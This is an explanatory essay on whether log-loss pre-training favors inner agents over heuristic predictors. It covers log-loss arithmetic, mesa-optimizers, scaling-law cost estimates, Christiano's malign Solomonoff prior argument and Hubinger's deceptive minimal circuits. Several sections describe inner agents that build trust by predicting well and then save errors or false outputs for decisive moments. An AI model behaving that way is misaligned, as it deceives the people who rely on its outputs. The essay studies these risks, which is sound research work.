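# Whether log-loss training favors inner consequentialist predictors over direct heuristic predictors

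## Two kinds of predictor and what log loss rewards

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. This procedure doesn't specify how the network computes those probabilities, so AI safety researchers have asked what kind of computation the network learns. It could learn many rules, each adjusting the prediction based on some feature of the text, or it could learn something closer to an agent, which has its own aim and predicts well because it has worked out that doing so serves that aim. The two might make the same predictions on every training text but behave differently when the network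 is put to a new use, so it matters which one training favors.

Suppose a text records a chess game and breaks off before White's twenty-first move. One network predicts the move from patterns, such as that players usually recapture after a capture in the center, or that a particular bishop move usually comes next in this opening. A second network works out where the pieces stand, looks a few moves ahead (if the knight takes, the queen is lost) and raises the probability of the move that begins that line. A third network contains an agent with a goal, which might be low prediction error or something unrelated to chess or text. The agent reasons that predicting this game correctly will help it achieve its goal, then works out the likely move by whatever means it has, including patterns and looking ahead. All three networks could assign the same probabilities.

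### Log loss

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what came next. Many papers call it cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A predictor that gave the next move a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69 nats, one that gave it 0.9 loses 0.11, and one that gave it 0.01 loses 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

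Suppose that in some position players choose among three moves, the first 70 percent of the time, the second 20 percent and the third 10 percent. A predictor that gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent loses 0.693, 1.204 or 1.609 nats, depending on the move, and on average

0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887 nats.

A predictor that gives the true percentages still has an average loss of 0.802 nats, because the players vary. This is the entropy of the data, and no predictor can do better from the same information. The remaining 0.085 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth.

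The split holds in general. Write p(x) for the true probability of a continuation x and q(x) for the predictor's. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of p(x) inside the average gives

expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which depends only on the data. The second is the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training can lower only the divergence, which depends on the network only through its output, q. Two networks with the same outputs in every context therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

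The same arithmetic shows that playing chess well and predicting chess moves well are different tasks. Suppose the first of the three moves is the strongest, and a predictor finds it by flawless calculation and gives it 98 percent, with 1 percent for each of the others. Its average loss is 1.40 nats, much worse than that of the rough guess of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Log loss rewards knowing what players of this kind do, including their blunders, and looking ahead helps only to the extent that it gives information about what they will play.

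Log loss may affect a predictor's internal design. With unlimited capacity, every design could in principle reach zero divergence from the true distribution, and the loss could not separate them. But real networks have finite capacity and training data, so some designs may get closer to the truth than others with the same resources. Gradient descent will tend toward those designs if it can reach them by small improvements. Whether an agent or a large set of rules is the better design therefore depends on how much capacity and data each needs to reach a given accuracy.

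### Look-ahead, inner optimization and aims

A *direct heuristic predictor* consists of many learned rules that map features of the context to a prediction without weighing alternatives against a goal. These rules can be sophisticated. They can build on one another from layer to layer, and some may track the whole board.

*Look-ahead* means computing something about later tokens or moves and using it to produce the present output. A network that holds information about a later move isn't looking ahead if that information has no effect on its prediction. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) compared look-ahead with "collections of simple heuristics" as explanations of how one strong chess network works, and found evidence for look-ahead.

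*Inner optimization* is computation inside the trained network that improves or selects candidates by an internal criterion. Look-ahead does not require it. A network may have learned that a certain kind of position leads to a certain three-move sequence, and it may compute the third move and use it in choosing the first without comparing the sequence with any other. To show optimization, an experimenter has to find the alternatives and the criterion, and show that the output depends on the result of the comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides part of this evidence by indicating that the same chess network processes several move sequences. This claim goes beyond look-ahead along one line and required further experiments. Even a mechanism that has been shown to run need not determine the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*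 (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network.

An *inner agent* is a part of the network that has an aim and predicts well because it reasons that doing so serves that aim. Optimization does not imply an aim of this sort.

A pocket calculator may find a square root by improving a guess until its square is close enough to the target. This is optimization by a criterion, but nobody thinks the calculator wants anything. In the chess case, the search's criterion is something like "good for White", not whether the network predicts well. Evidence for an inner agent would have to show that the network represents an aim beyond the position on the board and that its prediction depends on its reasoning about that aim. Such an agent would predict badly if it came to believe that a bad prediction would serve it better, whereas a search routine would keep returning strong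 moves.

The usual technical term in this area, *mesa-optimizer*, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through parameter settings. When the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). The objective of the network's search is the mesa-objective, which may differ from the training loss.

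The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues add that any system's behavior can be described as pursuing some objective, even if that objective is only to behave like a bottle cap. A network with low log loss therefore behaves as if it aimed at low log loss, but we can't infer its actual aims from this. They also warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside the network, because the term means only that the network carries out some optimization process. Saying that a network has an inner agent, in the sense used here, is therefore a stronger claim than saying it is a mesa-optimizer. In a footnote, they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but concede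 that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

Abram Demski addressed the "necessary" half in *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 work. In his terms, selection means trying out candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, while control means steering toward a target along the one path the system actually takes. A thermostat only controls. So does a guided missile that steers by fixed formulas, even though it may have a simple model of where its target is. A chess program does both, because it searches through many possible moves to steer a single game. The 2019 definition covers only selection, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. If he is right, an inner agent could pursue its aim through learned rules, and failing to find search in a network would not rule out such an agent.

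### What a network has to spend

A network's capacity has three parts: parameters, layers and computation per prediction. Parameters store what the network has learned. The number of layers sets how many steps it can take in sequence, because each layer works on the output of the one below, and a *forward pass*, one run from input to output, goes through each layer once. Computation per prediction is the total arithmetic in that run. In a dense network, which uses every parameter in every prediction, this is roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so computation grows with the number of parameters. Networks that use only some of their parameters for each token can add parameters without adding as much computation.

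A search needs few parameters because it reuses the same ones at every step. One rule for generating legal moves and one for judging positions work for any chess game, while a stock of patterns has to grow with the variety of positions. But running the search can take a lot of computation. With about thirty legal moves in each position, following every line for two turns leads to 900 positions, and for three turns to 27,000. A network can work on many positions in parallel, but it has to compute the position after a move before it can examine the replies. If each turn of look-ahead took ten layers, a network of eighty layers could look eight turns ahead only by leaving no layers for reading the board or converting the result into probabilities.

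The parameter saving is also smaller than it sounds in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a rule learned once works at all of them, but each layer normally has its own weights. To make eight moves in a row, updating the board after each, the network needs eight copies of the rule at eight depths. It can read values that lower layers computed at earlier positions, which spreads the work across positions, but the chain of steps still cannot be longer than the number of layers.

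*Amortization* means training a network to give directly the answers that a slower search would find. The network takes fewer steps but needs more parameters, and it may play like a searcher without doing any search. Hubinger and colleagues expected this conflict between pressures, in which a penalty on description length would favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time would work against them.

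### A break-even test

Scaling laws give a rough price for the parameters. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's loss to its size and its data. The best-known form is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain, according to the fit, with unlimited amounts of both. Differentiating with respect to N shows that one percent of the parameters is worth about

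0.01 · a · A/N^a

of loss. A mechanism that takes up one percent of the network has to save at least that much, averaged over all tokens, or the parameters would do more good elsewhere.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law and got values that fit the data better than DeepMind's own, with A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478. The DeepMind researchers then confirmed that their optimizer had stopped too early. For a network of 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, A/N^a is 0.0815 nats per token, and changing the number of parameters by one percent changes it by about 0.00028 nats per token.

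That looks like next to nothing, but few mechanisms help on every token. One that helps on a single token in a thousand must save about 0.28 nats there, which corresponds to raising the probability of the right token from 30 percent to 40. At one token in ten thousand it must save 2.8 nats and multiply the probability by 17. More generally, a mechanism that occupies a share s of the parameters and saves g nats on a fraction f of the tokens pays for itself if

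f · g > s · a · A/N^a,

where the right-hand side is about 0.028 · s at this size. There is a ceiling on g, since no mechanism can save more on average than the divergence that the rest of the network leaves at those tokens.

The number of parameters a chess mechanism can justify depends heavily on f. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the training text is a chess move. A chess mechanism with one percent of the parameters would have to save 28 nats per move, which is impossible in practice because a uniform guess among thirty legal moves loses only 3.4. A mechanism that saves one nat per move would justify about 0.035 percent of the parameters, which is still some 25 million in a network of this size. In a network trained only on chess games, f is close to one, and the same mechanism would easily justify its size.

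In the fit, one percent of a one-billion-parameter network is worth 0.0012 nats, more than four times as much as in the larger network. Larger networks can therefore give a fixed share of their parameters to rarer uses. This applies to specialized machinery of every kind, including extra chess heuristics as well as a chess search. To conclude that training favors the search, one would have to show that it reduces loss more than heuristics of the same size would on the same tokens.

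The estimate assumes that the mechanism's parameters are average ones and holds the data fixed. It compares networks trained from scratch at two sizes, rather than a finished network before and after a piece is cut out. It also does not account separately for sequential steps, the resource a search uses most. The runs behind the fit covered models from 70 million to a little over 16 billion parameters, so 70 billion is an extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colors of a published figure, which determined each loss only to within about 0.01 nats. Their standard error on a is 0.02. Changing a alone by that much changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6, although errors in A and a probably offset each other in part.

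Other fits give similar estimates. DeepMind's original values for A and a yield 0.00029 nats. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports A = 477.82 and a = 0.3473, which yields 0.00028 again. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three fits are based on the same training runs, and more flexible regressions in the 2026 paper describe those runs better than the Chinchilla formula does.

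A newer fit to different runs changes the formula itself. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that the Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and data, so that the value of extra parameters cannot depend on how much data the network gets. In the runs they measured it does depend on it: raising both together usually lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They put the sum of the two terms under a common exponent k,

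L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

and on their own grid of runs found k of about 0.31, where the Chinchilla law has k = 1. Putting their rounded coefficients into this formula, for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, gives about 0.0004 nats for one percent of the network. The additive formula fitted to the same grid gives 0.00035. The required saving on one token in a thousand rises to 0.35 or 0.4 nats, on a different text collection, so the comparison with the older figure is loose.

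Their results also show that the estimate of E depends on the equation being fitted. On the same grid, it falls from 1.75 to 1.14 when the exponent k is added. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs reach the scale where the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is a permanent floor. E therefore can't be reliably read as the entropy of text, or the loss above it as divergence that a better predictor might remove. The scaling laws give a rough estimate of how parameter count affects loss, but no reliable figure for how much loss better reasoning could still remove.

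The estimate of 0.00028 for the value of one percent of the parameters should also have a wide margin of error. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published collections, including the Chinchilla data, for alternative fits that match the observed runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. These factors do not apply directly to the 0.00028 estimate, but they are a good reason to treat it as an order of magnitude.

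An inner agent needs whatever patterns or look-ahead the prediction requires, plus a representation of its aim and the reasoning that leads from that aim to "predict this text well". If that reasoning reaches the same conclusion on every token of the training text, it doesn't change any probabilities or reduce the loss, but it still uses parameters and computation steps. A network with the same predictive machinery and no agent could use that capacity to reach a lower loss. The agent has the advantage only if its aim improves the predictive machinery, for instance by directing scarce computation to the parts of a text where it helps most.

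## Solomonoff induction: an ideal predictor in which agents are argued to win

An agent inside a network takes up parameters and computation that could have gone into better prediction. Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, gives more weight to shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that under these conditions the programs with the most weight may well use agents to make their predictions.

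### All programs at once

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of zeros and ones. Solomonoff induction considers all of them and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, which is the chance that L coin flips would spell it out. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

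M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the symbol a comes after x is M(xa)/M(x). Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them, one of 10 bits that prints 0 next and one of 13 bits that prints 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 appears, the shorter program drops out. (In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite string.)

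A program may also output probabilities instead of symbols. A surprise then lowers its weight without eliminating it, because the predictor multiplies the weight by the probability that the program gave to what came next. After some data, the weight of a program is

2^−length × (probability it gave to the data) = 2^−(length + loss),

where the loss is the program's total log loss in bits, that is, with logarithms to base 2. One bit is 0.69 nats.

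Why this is an ideal predictor follows in one step. The probability that the whole mixture gives to the data is the sum of these weights, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of p + length of p, for every program p.

If a program of 10,000 bits gives the true probabilities, Solomonoff induction's total log-loss is at most 10,000 bits higher than that of a predictor that used this program from the start, no matter how much data follows. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because it would have to determine which programs run forever without printing anything more.

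### The malign prior argument

Christiano's argument is about what the heavily weighted programs contain. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates it with examples and rough size estimates.

A very short program can simulate a whole world. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbors, takes only a few bytes in some programming languages. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop and 2 bytes for an instruction about which cell to read and when. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. The program contains no description of life, which appears because the program runs for long enough.

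Some of the inhabitants may understand their physics and notice how simple it is. They can infer that a short program for their world has sizable weight in any Solomonoff predictor run in another world. If they want to influence other worlds, they can simulate them and look for anyone about to base an important decision on such a predictor. They then copy the data that this predictor has been receiving into the part of their world from which their program probably reads its output, so the program predicts well and gains weight. When the decision is about to be made, the inhabitants write false data chosen to turn it their way.

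That last move is why people call the prior malign. The comparison between agents and direct rules depends on an earlier claim, that a program can produce our data by way of agents in another world and still be shorter than a program that produces the data directly. A direct program for a camera's signal has to encode the laws and initial state of our universe. It also has to specify where the camera is and how to read it, which could take a great many bits.

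Xu illustrates how running a program through another language can make it shorter. In an invented programming language, programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. A long program is much shorter if they type Python's "exec" command in this tenfold form and put the rest in quotation marks as ordinary Python. Nearly all the shortest programs in the invented language therefore run through ordinary Python and lose any safety feature that only the invented language has.

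Predicting through agents saves bits because the agents can ignore most data. They care only about data that somebody uses to make an important decision with a version of the prior that favors the agents' world. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If both guesses are right, ignoring the other data saves 30 to 40 bits. Direct programs instead spread their weight over every place from which one could read data, including places where nobody is making a decision.

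Forty bits is only five bytes, less than the low end of the range for the agents' world. But the direct program has to describe a world too, so the outcome depends on the difference between two totals that nobody can calculate. Xu also estimates that the observations behind an important decision hold at least a megabyte of information, far more than a thousand bytes for a world of agents. This comparison is of limited help because the agents' program also has to produce those particular observations, and it is shorter than the direct program only if the inhabitants' choice of target replaces enough of the megabyte.

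Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the program's inhabitants think of the deception themselves. Their thinking adds running time but no length. In a neural network, such thinking would take up steps in every forward pass.

### Length against accuracy

Let H be a direct program and C a program that predicts by way of agents. Dividing the weight of C by the weight of H and taking the logarithm gives

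log2 odds for C = (length of H − length of C) + (loss of H − loss of C).

All four quantities are in bits, and the losses are totals over the data so far.

Suppose C is 1,000 bits shorter, but H predicts better by 0.001 bits per token. Before any data arrive, the odds are 2^1,000 to 1 in favor of C. Each token reduces C's 1,000-bit lead by 0.001 bits, so after a million tokens the odds are even. After another 10,000 tokens, they favor H by 2^10 to 1, or about 1,000 to 1.

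Language models train on far more than a million tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, and over that much text H would overcome the same 1,000-bit head start if it were better by 0.0000000007 bits per token. Length decides between two programs only when their predictions are almost equally good. If they are exactly as good, the shorter program keeps its 1,000-bit advantage however much data follows.

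Christiano's inhabitants have a reason to keep C's predictions as good as they can, since every error lowers C's weight. But C can make some errors without losing its lead over H. If C gives the actual next token a probability of 0.1 percent and H gives it 50 percent, C loses about 9 bits relative to H. With a lead of 1,000 bits, C could do this 111 times before the odds became even.

These odds describe a mixture that keeps and reweights every program. Gradient descent changes a single set of parameters in small steps, so it won't jump from H to C just because C would have more weight in the mixture.

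### Would the agents' program be shorter?

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gave up part of his earlier position. He had rejected the argument because he thought Solomonoff induction treats evidence correctly. If it gave serious weight to the possibility that its data came from a simulation, he reasoned, then so should we, and there would be no attack.

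Unlike people, Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that whatever is reasoning about the universe sits inside it, in a brain or a computer, so its mixture of programs also gives weight to streams of data from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. A direct program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. A civilization that wants to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers, so its program needs almost no extra bits for this. Wyeth can't tell whether describing the physics of the other world takes more bits than pointing directly to our planet and the sensor on it, and concludes only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

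Wyeth still has many reservations. The other world has to be simple, and life probably has to evolve there fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. The program can't avoid this requirement by containing a ready-made description of intelligence, because a direct program could use the same description to find the sensor. The civilization has to care a great deal about universes it will never visit and have enough computing power to simulate them. It may also need to coordinate with rival civilizations that want something else. Its program also loses weight each time it gives some probability to an intervention and none comes. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

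*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different difficulty. Nobody inside a program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone who literally uses it. They would have to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions without being able to compute it. A commenter replied that such gaps between understanding and computing are very common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

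A more basic problem is that the inhabitants never see the output of their own program. Nothing in their world shows them where the program reads, or whether it writes a 1 or a 0 for what it finds there. Christiano answers that they could write their message in many likely places at once. Only a tiny fraction of the possible reading rules would pick it up, but he is confident that this fraction is larger than the fraction of rules for our own universe that would pick up the pixels of a particular camera. Neither he nor his critics have calculated either fraction.

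Even if focusing on important decisions saves bits, a program might get the same saving without any agents. It could sample other programs according to the prior, keep those whose worlds contain someone who makes decisions with that prior, and predict from the programs it kept. Christiano answers that this program would have to contain a description of the prior in the machine's own language, which would take far more bits than the rules of a simple universe whose inhabitants will work out the prior. Critics reply that describing the universe has a similar overhead, because its physics has to give rise to computers that can work out the prior. This is the central disagreement over whether agents or direct rules would win, and it depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody has written.

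Christiano has since given a version of the argument that doesn't need other universes. A random program is a poor first guess about the world, and anyone with time to think could make a better one before seeing any data, for instance by ruling out worlds in which nobody exists to ask the question. A short program that does this reasoning has a better prior than the predictor that contains it. It will beat the direct programs if describing it takes fewer bits than its better prior saves. Christiano expects the simplest programs of this kind to have goals, and he thinks the same thing could happen in neural networks, which also start from a prior that nobody would endorse on reflection. He says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. His preferred remedy is to give the outer system a prior so good that no agent inside it can do better.

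In this version, an agent could justify the capacity it uses by improving the predictive machinery. But the benefit comes from the better prior, which an inference routine with no aim could also have. Christiano's expectation that the simplest good priors will be goal-directed needs a separate argument, and he gives little support for it beyond the story about evolved civilizations.

### Limits on time and length

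A program that predicts by simulating another universe needs an enormous amount of running time. One proposed remedy, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. This penalty is mild, since running for 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits. A program that ran that long would keep two thirds of a 1,000-bit advantage over one that finished almost at once. Xu thinks the speed prior might reduce the weight of agents but doesn't expect it to rule them out.

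A fixed limit is more drastic. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers only programs of T bits that use no more than s cells of memory and t steps. All of them start with the same weight, but short programs keep their advantage, because many strings of T bits consist of the same short program followed by bits that make no difference. The bound on the loss survives in this form:

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of p + length of p, for every program p within the limits.

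The proof is the same as before, but the limited predictor is no longer guaranteed to come close to the true source of the data. If no program within the limits can reproduce the true probabilities, even the best one diverges somewhat from them on each prediction, and the bound includes the sum of these divergences. The guarantee also depends somewhat more on the choice of machine, because a program that takes t steps on one machine may need on the order of t log t steps on another, as well as extra bits to describe the first machine.

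If programs are limited to what a real computer could run, none can simulate a universe from its beginning. This excludes the evolved civilizations, but also the direct program that simulates our own universe up to the camera. The remaining programs are approximations, as most scientific models are. A compact reasoning procedure with a goal could be among them, but it would have to reason within t steps.

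The bound doesn't rule out such an agent either. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one participant relied on the bound to defend limited induction, and another objected that inner agents predict well on average and could choose when to be wrong. The objection is mathematically sound. If the best direct program has 10,000 bits, the mixture may lose up to 10,000 bits more than that program, and the bound doesn't restrict where the extra loss occurs. Giving the true outcome a probability a thousand times too low adds about 10 bits of loss, so the bound allows about a thousand such errors, and an agent could save them for the occasions that matter to it.

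Bushnaq derives a similar bound for neural networks, using a predictor's share of parameter space instead of its program length. If a fraction 2^−1,000 of the parameter settings in a fixed range give nearly the same probabilities as a certain predictor on every possible input, that predictor counts as 1,000 bits long. An agent would then be "shorter" than a set of direct rules if more parameter settings produced the agent's predictions than the rules' predictions.

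This is closer to the networks in question, but the bound applies to Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings, and gradient descent doesn't do that. We also don't know whether a predictor that is short as a program is also short as a network. Bushnaq guesses that program-based induction can match any network with a modest overhead in bits, but doubts that the reverse holds for every architecture. He hoped to prove the reverse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but found this harder than he had expected. If the reverse fails for ordinary transformers, the existence of a short program for an agent is weak evidence about how easily such a network could contain one.

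### Smallest circuits

A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates wired together without loops, so it needs another set of gates to repeat an operation. The number of gates therefore measures the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. Similarly, a transformer needs a separate copy of a rule at each depth where the rule is used.

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting one person's behavior to a given accuracy, can be a "daemon", meaning an agent that happens to have a motive for predicting well but might lose it under other conditions. He suspected that it can't. If the agent has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and assume the conclusion. This is also the basic argument against an inner agent in a network of limited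 capacity.

Christiano couldn't prove the intuition. The natural proof would show how to convert any circuit that contains an agent into a smaller one that doesn't. But the agent's computation might be cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient method could find the part to remove, even if a smaller circuit exists. He also warned that almost all realistic learning is strongly biased toward simplicity, for example because networks use the same weights in many places, so an answer about circuits would not settle what training produces.

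Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, gave an answer later that year in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* His construction starts with a collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". He assumes the tasks are so varied that the smallest circuit with a certain average score contains a learning algorithm rather than stored solutions. This algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that suits the task at hand and then runs it. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task.

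He then combines the tasks into one. Each run of the combined task starts in one of the original tasks, chosen uniformly at random, and stays there. The expected score on the combined task therefore equals the average score on the collection, so the smallest circuit for one is also the smallest for the other. Since that circuit runs a deceptive policy in part of the combined task, there is a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

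The proof only transfers a property from many tasks to one. As a commenter pointed out, it never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so the same steps would work for any other property. The rest of the argument depends on the two assumptions, and readers disputed the first. They objected that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write down the solution, whereas the smallest circuit could have the right heuristics built in. Hubinger replies that stored solutions take more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm doesn't have to grow. His second assumption relies on the fact that a small, fast learner need not search for small, fast policies. If it searches for simple ones, the worries about short programs apply to its search inside the circuit.

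Hubinger's example does not refute a narrower version of Christiano's intuition. The circuit contains a learner that finds an agent only while the circuit runs, rather than a built-in agent that decides on each input whether to predict well. Any deception that lowers the circuit's score on the tasks used to select it also counts against the circuit, so the agent would have to behave well on most of those tasks. Hubinger adds that the example doesn't straightforwardly apply to real machine learning systems.

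### Networks trained on random programs

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but a network can learn to imitate parts of it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to imitate all of it, using the output of random programs as training data. The outputs of programs written by coin flips follow the Solomonoff prior, so a network that reaches the lowest possible log loss on them predicts as the prior does. The researchers proved versions of this result with limits on program length, running time and output. The proofs assume that the network has enough capacity and that training finds the right parameters, which the researchers call unrealistic.

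For the experiments, they built BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions. They generated random programs and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network on these outputs. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Each kind of network came in three sizes, and each network was trained on 64 million sequences. For comparison, they trained other networks on two simpler sources: a family of random processes in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, and a mixture of 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

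On the random processes, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a recurrent network, both matched context tree weighting, a known algorithm that gives the best possible predictions. When the test sequences were four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. On the algorithmic tasks, the large transformer was clearly the best network. On the random programs, larger networks again had lower loss, and all of them beat a benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs that generated the data. The benchmark is loose and the true Solomonoff predictions can't be computed, so the results don't show how close the networks came to them. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs trained this way improved most on the random processes.

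Grau-Moya and colleagues take the match with context tree weighting as a sign that the transformer averages over many hypotheses, as that algorithm does. But they compared only the predictions, not the networks' internal workings. A network that had learned direct rules for turning counts of recent symbols into probabilities could produce the same curves. The experiment also doesn't test Christiano's argument, because a program that runs for 1,000 steps in 200 memory cells cannot simulate a world in which agents could evolve.

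## Pre-trained language models: simulator or inner agent

A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained further for behavior. It learns mostly from text that people wrote. People plan, and rules about which words usually follow which seem least likely to predict what someone writes while carrying out a plan. Most arguments that low loss requires an inner agent therefore rely on such text.

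Suppose a landlord has kept his tenant Ruth's deposit. Ruth emails her sister that she photographed every room the day she moved out. She then emails the landlord to ask for a list of the damage, without mentioning the photographs, because she wants him to commit to specific claims before he sees her evidence. He answers that the floor is scratched and the oven door is broken. A base model that reads these emails has to predict Ruth's reply.

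A model that predicts only from how such disputes usually continue might give the word "photographs" a probability of 2 percent where Ruth uses it. A model that also tracks what Ruth knows and wants might give it 40 percent, which would reduce its loss on that word by about 3 nats. By the Chinchilla estimate, saving that much on one token in ten thousand would lower average loss about as much as adding one percent more parameters to a 70-billion-parameter network, so machinery for tracking people's plans could well be worth the parameters it uses. But this machinery could be a collection of patterns about people like Ruth, a model of Ruth's own planning, or a planner with its own goal.

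### When search is worth building

Hubinger and colleagues set out the case for search in their 2019 work on mesa-optimizers. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so picking one policy out of a million takes about 20 bits. Reaching a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Gradient descent can supply them during training by tuning the network's rules, or the network can supply them during each run by searching.

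Their toy model compares the two. Let N be the number of different situations in the training data, and suppose that each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits per run costs f(x) of them, and the rest goes into rules spread over all N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. If each extra bit of search costs more than the last, the best choice is the x at which f′(x) = N, or as much search as training can afford if that is less. Suppose P is a million bits and f(x) is 10x². With 100 situations, the best search contributes 5 bits and raises the total per situation from 10,000 bits to 10,002.5. With 10,000 situations, rules alone supply only 100 bits each, and the best choice is to spend almost everything on a search that contributes 316.

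More variety therefore favors search, but only because the model assumes that situations have nothing in common. Ruth's exact emails are unique, but thousands of people have disputed a bill or held back evidence, and a rule that works for them may work for her. If a bit of tuning helps in a thousand situations, dividing it by N understates its value. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications and note that the network's computation per run limits x. For many networks of the time, they expected "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", because developers spent far more computation on training the networks than on running them.

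A search routine can also take less space to store than the solution it finds. Suppose the path through a maze passes 10,000 two-way junctions. Storing every turn takes 10,000 bits, whereas a path-finding routine that fits into 300 characters of code takes about 2,400 bits and solves other mazes too. A training process biased toward short descriptions might therefore find the routine even if it trains on only one maze. But a routine that extends the path one junction at a time needs 10,000 sequential steps, far more than a forward pass has. Methods that join short stretches into longer ones need fewer steps but much more computation per step.

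For text, the equivalent of the path-finder would be a routine that predicts a person's likely actions from their beliefs and aims. The same routine could work for Ruth, her landlord and a general on campaign, while direct rules might need separate patterns for each. How much this saves depends on how much of the prediction comes from the routine. Much of predicting Ruth's email depends on knowledge about deposits, photographs and the tone people take with landlords, and the network has to store that knowledge with or without the routine.

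Gradient descent also has to reach search through small improvements. A new pattern about angry tenants can lower the loss a little on its own, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. They expect greater capacity to make search easier to reach, since a larger network can represent more algorithms.

Evolution tuned organisms for reproduction and produced brains that plan, so people often cite it as a precedent for inner consequentialists. But evolution is under pressure to find compact designs because DNA determines the structure of a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent lacks this source of pressure because it sets each parameter directly.

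### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) uses an example to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The text is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever writes the list only has to multiply, but a network that predicts it from left to right sees each product first and has to factor it. With 50-digit primes, a predictor that can't factor has a loss of about 110 nats on the first prime, while one that can factor has almost none.

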